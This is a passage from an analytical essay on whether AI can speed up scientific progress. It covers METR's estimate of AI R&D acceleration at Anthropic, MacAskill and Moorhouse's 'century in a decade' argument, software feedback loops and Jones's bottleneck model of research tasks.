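They also think more papers could do harm. Scientists can read only so much, and in a crowded field they tend to rely on work that everyone already cites, so new ideas are harder to notice. Researchers who use AI without understanding it well also make mistakes that reviewers miss. A common one is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected examples from about 30 fields, affecting hundreds of papers.

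Their deepest worry is that AI could improve predictions without improving the theory behind them. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding more circles to the planets' paths. A neural network could have made those predictions even more accurate, which would have removed one of the reasons to look for a better theory.

Requarth makes a similar case about biology in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrowing the image of a motorway that gets extra lanes even though a tollbooth is causing the queue. The tollbooth stands for peer review, funding and the way universities reward publication.

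The paradox is weaker evidence than it looks. Fishing out, in which the easier discoveries are made first, would also produce steady progress from a growing number of researchers. With fewer papers, science might have slowed much more. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that attention is scarce is better supported.

The strongest evidence against the essay's argument is the 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which are clearly not filler for a publication list. Lean checked the proofs, so mathematicians did not have to wait for referees. The methods behind the VP ≠ VNP proof soon helped with another problem, which is the kind of advance that the essay suggests AI might crowd out.

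This reply is strong for mathematics but much weaker for fields where a computer cannot check the answer, and those fields employ most scientists. The Riemann proof also gives the essay some support, since few people can yet explain why it works.

Productivity statistics and counts of breakthrough patents, the usual measures of progress, lag years behind invention. A real acceleration that began in 2025 might therefore not show up in either yet, so the lack of a visible increase is weak evidence for or against a speedup.

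Programming offers a quicker comparison, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang traced AI's effect from the code people write to the software others use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers were producing more than twice as much code per release as before. Some of that code may have made the software more reliable, which a count of releases would miss. But measuring only the code would have greatly overestimated the gain to users, and counting papers could overestimate scientific progress in the same way.

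### The case of AI R&D

METR, an outside group, has examined progress in AI R&D using a developer's own records. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, conducting about 15 interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

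METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's index assumes that a model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, will have an expected score of

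1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting this curve to all the scores at once gives every model a value of C, even if two models took different tests. METR then compared how fast C rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year, and it is uncertain how points relate to usefulness outside the tests.

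METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and that one team member was offered a job by Anthropic during the period and declined. METR has still been willing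 to contradict the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The most serious objection is that the faster pace may have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a short post that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company began training them at scale to reason step by step. Coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from such training later. If so, AI doing research contributed much less to the faster pace, and there is less reason to expect the pace to double again.

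*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) addresses a related doubt, that one unusually strong model created the appearance of a trend. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that doubt hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a late gain from reasoning training would also have improved the unreleased models. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI might answer nostalgebraist's objection, but Anthropic removed them.

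If METR is right about the cause, researchers at Anthropic must be working far more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. The growth of computing power had not accelerated, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

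Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. The easiest discoveries also get used up, which raises the requirement further, and Cotra estimates that it is roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but self-reports are weak evidence and a different formula would give a different answer. On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in researchers' work has only doubled the pace of progress, in a field whose experiments run on computers.

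## Why might AI bring a century of progress in a decade?

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic took a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' work. People who expect a much larger acceleration in science mostly accept that returns to research effort diminish like this. They think AI will raise effort by so much, and for so long, that progress will speed up anyway.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most detailed case for a "century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI will probably bring as much technological progress in ten years as the past rate would give in a hundred. In their account, the decade begins soon after AI systems do as much research as people do, whenever that happens.

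### The argument

The argument starts from the slow growth of human research effort, which has risen by about 4% a year over the past century, doubling about every 18 years.

AI research effort, also counted in equivalent human researchers, grows much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and larger training runs cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year. As a check, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

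At some point, which they call parity, AI research effort would match that of all human researchers. In 2025 they thought this would probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one. The change would be abrupt. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, AI systems that contributed 4% as much as human researchers would contribute equally a year later, and 25 times as much a year after that.

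The last premise is that rapid growth continues after parity. In the paper's conservative case, power shortages stop the largest training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, efficiency still rises 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive case, it grows 25-fold a year.

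MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort. They get that figure by dividing AI's growth rate of 2,400% a year by the human rate of 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort grows only about 80 times faster. The 600 figure is therefore misleading, but their main calculation does not depend on it.

### How much effort a century takes

The calculation uses the idea production function, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ. Suppose that research effort R has grown at a rate n for a long time, so that progress has settled into a steady pace. Effort then starts to grow at a faster rate m and does so for T years. Moving the A terms to one side and adding up progress over time gives

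(A_T / A_0)^(1−φ) = 1 + n·(e^(λmT) − 1)/m

For a normal century, m = n and T = 100, so the right-hand side becomes e^(100λn). A century of progress in a decade requires the right-hand side to reach the same value with T = 10. The value of φ doesn't affect the answer, because stronger fishing out makes new advances harder but also reduces the amount of progress in a normal century.

With λ = 1 and n = 4%, a normal century multiplies A^(1−φ) by about 55. To match that in ten years, effort must almost double every year and finish about 900 times as high as it began. When λ is lower, more of the extra effort goes to waste and the requirement rises:

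| λ | Rise in effort needed over the decade | Growth needed each year | Progress in ten years if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | about 310 years' worth |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | about 280 years' worth |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | about 220 years' worth |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a lower requirement, "600 or more". In their footnotes, they take λ = 0.75 and 1 − φ = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, which implies that productivity normally grows 1.25% a year and rises about 3.5-fold in a century. They then assume that research effort jumps 21.5-fold at once, enough to make progress ten times as fast, and grows 40% a year for the next ten years to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. The total increase in effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. The early jump lowers the requirement because the extra researchers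 have the whole decade to work.

The 40% is slightly too low, however. To keep progress at ten times its normal pace for the full decade, effort must grow as much after the jump as it normally would in a century. That is about 50-fold, but growth of 40% a year gives only 29-fold. Correcting this raises the requirement to about 1,100-fold, close to the "roughly 1,000x" the paper uses later. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping first, it needs to rise about 2,700-fold.

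These differences hardly matter beside a ten million-fold increase. At fivefold growth, λ would have to be below about 0.27 to prevent a century of progress in a decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that it is above 0.5. A sceptic therefore has to argue that effort will grow far less, or that the formula does not hold for such a large increase.

### Are the growth rates right?

The estimate that running costs fall tenfold a year is probably too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive it partly from "effective training compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. This measure grows more than tenfold a year, and they assume that each doubling halves the cost of running a model. But one of their footnotes points to a smaller effect. Under the usual rules for sizing language models, halving the running cost takes four times the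 effective training compute, so a tenfold increase would cut the cost only about threefold.

Later evidence agrees with the footnote. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that models need about 3.2 times less computing power each year to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices have fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year in studies cited in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder.

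The estimate for computing power, however, now looks too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in total AI chip capacity of about 3.3-fold a year. AI research effort would then grow roughly tenfold a year (3.3 × 3.2), if companies keep giving research the same share of their chips. That is well below 25-fold but twice the conservative case.

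Such growth may not last. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if algorithms stopped improving, so both factors could slow together. Even doubling the stock of chips every year would mean a thousand times as many after a decade, along with the power plants to run them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition and other obstacles have led to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data centre projects in three years. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. This casts doubt on the conservative case, which assumes that efficiency keeps rising 2.5-fold a year after those runs have stopped growing.

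The calculation allows for considerably slower growth in effort, though. With λ = 0.75, the decade would still bring about 165 years' worth of progress if effort tripled each year, and about 80 if it doubled.

The 4% figure for human effort is also uncertain, though the growth rates are not the weakest part of the argument. The figure is based on the number of researchers, which leaves out the better computers and software that people, like AI systems, get every year. If human effort had really been growing 6% a year, a normal century would contain more research, but fivefold growth would still compress nearly 200 years into the decade.

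### Do more chips mean more research effort?

The step from computing power to research effort is less secure. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge assuming that research effort grows in line with computing power, and say there is "room for disagreement" about this. Records of use give some reason to doubt the assumption. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very low, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's total research effort grew nearly as much.

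Measuring research effort as a single number also implies that enough weak researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in effect, that their count is too low, because developers can use extra computing power to make models smarter as well as more numerous. They cite a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people voted on them. Kasparov won. The example shows that ability can be worth more than numbers, but it also supports Tadepalli, since all those players together could not match Kasparov. Extra copies of a model are valuable for work it can already do well, but may be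 worth very little for other work.

Much therefore depends on what AI systems can do when they reach parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse take parity to mean that AI systems can collectively do almost all of the cognitive work in research. This is more demanding than equal totals, which AI could reach by doing an enormous amount of some tasks and none of others, leaving people to do the rest. Parity in this stricter sense takes longer to reach, but it makes later growth in the number of AI systems much more useful.

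Their evidence that parity was near came mostly from benchmarks. By early 2025, the best models outscored experts with PhDs on difficult science questions and matched specialists on machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours. As they admit, these tests have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas researchers must choose which directions to pursue and often wait days for a result. The 2026 proofs are much better evidence of research ability, although they come from fields where a computer can check the answer.

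AI models have also progressed to longer tasks faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from a doubling every seven months. Tadepalli uses METR's updated figure for the period since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. The tasks are mostly in software, so the trend is a better guide to parity in AI R&D than in chemistry or history.

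### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

Even if every AI researcher were as good as a person, ten million times as many researchers might not be able to work usefully at the same time. The idea production function accounts for some waste through λ, but in it each doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot stay true as the number of researchers grows without limit.

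Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes using today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, each depending on the one before. AI research also involves steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need to learn from one another's results before they can choose sensible next steps.

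Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating AI agents would let a company use more of them on one project. Trammell thinks these tools have historically improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the bigger constraint. This could change if the number of researchers exploded. Suppose full automation would make progress accelerate indefinitely if tools were not a constraint. If the tools keep pace with research effort, progress will still accelerate indefinitely. If they lag behind effort but improve faster than technology in general, progress will accelerate more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

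MacAskill and Moorhouse considered a version of this objection in a footnote, for which they thank Trammell. They replaced R^λ with a logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of multiplying it. They also ignored fishing out. Under these assumptions, a ten-million-fold rise in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal rate. They concede that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer clear, especially with fishing out added back.

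The concession should probably go further, because 19.6% is the rate at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the average over the ten years is between 10% and 11%, about seven times the normal rate, so the decade would bring roughly 70 years' worth of progress. With tenfold growth, which is closer to the rate in 2026, it would bring about 95 years' worth. Fishing out would lower both figures. The decade would still be extraordinary, but the large margin in the original calculation is gone. That margin came from taking a formula fitted to slow growth in human research and applying it to far faster growth.

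AI researchers may have advantages that offset the limit. New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, without years of training, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Individual systems may also become much better at choosing what to try, so they would need fewer rounds.

Greater variety within AI teams would help too, although today's systems have little of it. Copies of the same model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

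Researchers have barely studied how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents start to duplicate work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show where the limit lies and how much it rises with better coordination tools.

### The software feedback loop

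The conservative case does not depend on AI accelerating its own development. If AI did accelerate it, parity could come sooner and research effort could grow faster afterwards. This could happen through a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the algorithms further.

A feedback loop does not necessarily lead to acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers, including Xerox's own, trips to the library, so it must have slightly sped up the design of the next photocopier. The effect faded almost immediately. The same could happen with AI if the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of its successor, the second managed only a 1.5-fold gain, and the gains kept shrinking.

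The idea production function gives the condition for acceleration. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. If the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, research effort is proportional to A, so

dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ)

The growth rate of A rises over time only if λ + φ > 1, or equivalently if λ/(1 − φ) > 1. That ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total past research effort. For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse use values that imply a ratio of about 0.3, far below 1. For software, most published central estimates are higher, between 0.8 and about 2, based on fields such as computer chess, computer vision and language models. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

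Tadepalli reaches a similar result with a model that also tracks which tasks AI can do. The loop accelerates only if the share of research tasks AI can perform and its output per chip on those tasks both grow fast enough. If only output per chip grows, people remain the constraint on the tasks AI can't do. If AI only learns new tasks, it has to spread the same computing power over more of them.

The share of tasks seems to be growing more than fast enough, with a ratio of 3.45 when only 1 is needed. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It has improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff numbers at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52).

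Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. Better data on efficiency would do more to settle the question than better data on everything else in the model combined.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. By their rough calculation, it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive.

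To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. AI gave programmers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be even lower. But 9% is an average, and the benefit per point seems to be rising, so the loop may have become stronger by late 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

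Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that it determines how explosive growth can be. Many models predict a mathematical singularity, in which ability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. If AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AI needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years.

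This works only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If companies always need at least, say, a month to design, train and test a new system, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and ability stays finite. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme scenarios but only slightly weakens the idea of a century of progress in a decade, which doesn't require anything close to infinite growth.

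### How forecasts have fared

Some measures of AI ability have risen faster than forecasters expected. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than random guessing, but 18 months later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people had predicted slower progress, but their own extrapolation for longer tasks has also turned out too slow.

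These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that put parity far off because they assume AI progress will slow soon. They are much weaker evidence that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade. Test scores show how quickly AI is improving, but they don't measure λ. The argument also needs AI research effort to turn into new technology, including in fields that depend on physical experiments.

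Researchers were divided well before the recent advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey on the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all R&D. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, as in surveys since 2016. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within 30 years.

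The feedback loop itself is still uncertain. In August 2025, METR asked a panel whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

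## How much do experiments and other slow steps limit the speed-up?

How far AI can speed up science depends on how much of research is thinking and how strongly the other steps limit overall progress. A biologist with a thousand AI assistants still has to wait for cells to grow. The idea production function doesn't capture this limit, because it has a single term for research effort and so assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else.

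### The marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Economists use "marginal return" for what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

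Greater intelligence may at first do little to speed up research that is limited by other factors. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A shortage of data can also slow research. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, and Amodei expects that even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, habits and governments slow down other work, and AI cannot overcome physical limits such as the speed of light.

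Amodei thinks AI will eventually find ways around many of these limits. It might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on animals, or help to build the instruments that collect missing data. For biology, Amodei guesses that AI could make progress about ten times as fast. Amodei reasons that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

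The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. In hindsight, we also tend to overlook the ideas that seemed just as promising but failed. Amodei accepts that experiments impose some minimum delay, and is very sceptical that biology could make a hundred years of progress in one year.

### Jones's model

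Benjamin Jones replaces such guesses with three quantities that researchers could measure in each field: the share of research tasks that AI does, how good it is at them, and the bottleneck parameter θ. His version of the idea production function is

dA/dt = c·A^φ·(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each research task, and the average runs over all the tasks. The last term takes the place of R^λ, and θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so very high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the lowest values count for more.

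At θ = −1 the formula gives the *harmonic* average, which one gets by averaging the reciprocals 1/r and then taking the reciprocal of the result. This is the right average for steps that follow one another. If r is the speed of a step, 1/r is the time it takes, and the times add up. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a share f of its running time on one part, and engineers make that part S times as fast, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

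1 / (1 − f + f/S)

The factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. Jones (2026) gave the simplest case in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. If output is 1 on every task and AI then becomes infinitely good at half of them, the harmonic average of output rises only from 1 to 2.

To put numbers on research, Jones starts from what it costs. Pay accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD data, so he treats the other third as spending on machines. Suppose AI makes all of today's machine tasks k times as productive. With θ = −1 and a machine share of s, progress speeds up by a factor of

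1 / (1 − s·(1 − 1/√k))²

With s at one third, a hundredfold improvement (k = 100) makes progress about 2.04 times as fast, and an infinite improvement makes it 2.25 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes well before the machines are perfect.

The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. Machine tasks cause a third of the delay, so removing them makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. Those tasks also become free, so laboratories can spend the money on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. This second gain assumes that laboratories can pay for 50% more of the remaining tasks. If there are no more skilled technicians to hire, the maximum speed-up is closer to 1.5.

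Much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators, which better AI doesn't replace. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up progress 1.44 times. That is far less than a century of progress in a decade, but it would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times as high as today after 150 years.

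The maximum speed-up rises quickly once AI also takes over work that people do now. The table gives this maximum, calculated from Jones's formula, if AI becomes infinitely good at all the machine tasks and some share of the human ones. The first column of results uses θ = −1, and the other two are for weaker bottlenecks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 | θ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
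| None | 2.25 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 | about 730 |
| 90% | 225 | about 3,400 | about 11 million |

With θ = −1, the share of human tasks that AI takes over matters much more than how well it does them. A century of progress in a decade means a tenfold pace, which is out of reach until AI takes over slightly more than half of those tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60%, machines must become about 100 times as productive as today's, but at 80% they need to be only about ten times as productive. Even if machines did half of all tasks at the start and then took over the rest, the pace of progress would only slightly more than double if they worked no better than they do now.

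The largest figures in the table depend on AI replacing physical equipment as well as people. If half of the machine spending still goes to equipment that AI can't improve, the same formula with θ = −1 gives a ceiling of about 18 at 90% automation, instead of 225. Even with every human task automated, the ceiling would be 36. A tenfold pace would then require AI to take over nearly 80% of human tasks, which might be possible, but a laboratory could not do it with software alone.

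All of these are short-run gains per dollar of research spending, and fishing out would reduce them as knowledge accumulated. Progress would rise in proportion to the research budget, so total progress could exceed the ceilings if society spent more. The model also counts costs but not time. Keeping a dish of cells in an incubator for two weeks costs very little, but the wait may determine how long the whole project takes. For slow but cheap steps, results would probably arrive later than the model implies.

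### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The best direct evidence for θ near −1 comes from a 2019 study of research teams by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They used citations to papers and patents to estimate each team member's strength, then tested which type of average of these strengths best predicted how well the team's joint work did. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, each analysed separately, the estimate of θ was always below zero, and it was about −1 in the median field. This means that a weak member lowered a team's results more than an equally exceptional strong member raised them.

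Applying this result to AI is a large leap. The study compared teams with different people, not different tasks or machines. Colleagues can take over some of a weak co-author's work, but they cannot do the work of an incubator, so the study may understate the bottlenecks that AI will face. But teams with a weak member may also have chosen easier projects, which would make that member look more harmful than they were. And the differences between scientists are tiny compared with the improvements that people expect from AI, so the formula has to hold far outside the range that Ahmadpoor and Jones observed.

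Jones also gives historical examples in which one research task improved enormously but the field's overall progress did not speed up to match. Statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists did not start to understand the economy ten times as fast. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similar margin, but astronomers still can't explain dark matter. AlphaFold does only one of the many steps in designing a drug, and many of the others are experimental.

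These examples establish that doing one task superbly is not enough, but they are weak evidence for any exact value of θ. If calculation made up 5% of an economist's work, a millionfold improvement would only double the pace of progress even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Fishing out could also hide a real acceleration, and Jones admits that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. His argument from failure is also limited. A rocket without an engine won't fly, however good its other parts are, which is a reason to think that θ is zero or lower in rocket design. But this doesn't help us choose between −1 and −0.1, and the table shows that the difference matters a lot.

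Researchers have studied θ most closely in AI R&D, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from estimates of θ for the wider economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If thinking and computing power count equally, and the supply of computing power is fixed, those estimates imply that unlimited thinking could make AI software improve at most 2 to 100 times as fast. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and believes that θ in AI R&D is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

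Several of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. They also tend to be closer to zero when measured over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. AI systems might be able to reorganise their work in days.

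The most persuasive reason, which is specific to AI, is that the supposedly fixed input grows as research advances. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can run fewer experiments close to that size. Davidson sees no sign that algorithms improved more slowly as a result, which counts against the objection that only such large experiments are informative.

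Cotra estimated that algorithms at Anthropic were improving 2 to 3 times as fast, with no faster growth in computing power. This is a rough check on how strong the bottlenecks in AI R&D are. If θ were −1 and thinking and computing power counted equally, even infinitely many AI researchers could at most have doubled the pace. So if the estimate is right, either the bottlenecks are weaker than θ = −1 implies or thinking counts for more than half. Cotra's square-root formula is the case θ = 0.

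Estimates from AI R&D don't carry over easily to biology or materials science, and are likely to understate the bottlenecks in laboratory science. A better algorithm can shrink an experiment on a language model, but it doesn't make yeast divide faster. Davidson makes a similar point about factories, where engineers have no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Jones suggests measuring θ in each field by breaking real projects into tasks, varying the effort put into each one, and recording how the result changes. As a model, he points to PaperBench, a test that splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

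### Can abundant thinking get round the slow steps?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make some allowance for experiments by supposing that physical limits increase tenfold the growth in research effort needed to achieve a century of progress in a decade. Even in their conservative case, research effort grows by far more than this, so the allowance makes little difference to their conclusion.

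An allowance of this kind works only if more thinking can always compensate for slow experiments. If θ is below zero, the speed-up has a limit, however much thinking is added. With θ = −1, an AI that took over 40% of human tasks could raise the pace at most 6.25 times, whether research effort grew a thousandfold or a trillionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse do assume that AI will do almost all of the *cognitive* work in research, which could easily be more than half of what researchers do. The disagreement with Jones is then about how much of the remaining work needs manual labour, equipment and waiting, and whether AI can reduce it.

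Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes making such disagreements concrete by picking a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI considers it plausible that automated AI research would make AI much better very quickly, because the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. But it finds that hardly anyone has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to build, even for excellent AI.

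MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields need not hold back fast ones. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, there could be a century of progress on average if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough. The arithmetic is correct, and mathematicians don't have to wait for a particle accelerator. But the argument is much weaker by Epoch AI's test, because an average raised by mathematics does little for someone who wants a working fusion reactor. The argument is most convincing for people who care about the amount of new knowledge rather than one particular result.

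More thinking can make each experiment more useful. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative ones and analysing the results in far more detail than people have time for. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

Calculation has sometimes spared engineers from working on designs that could not succeed. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space and gunpowder rockets could not. Even so, the first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later, and Epoch AI says it chose its examples because they had worked.

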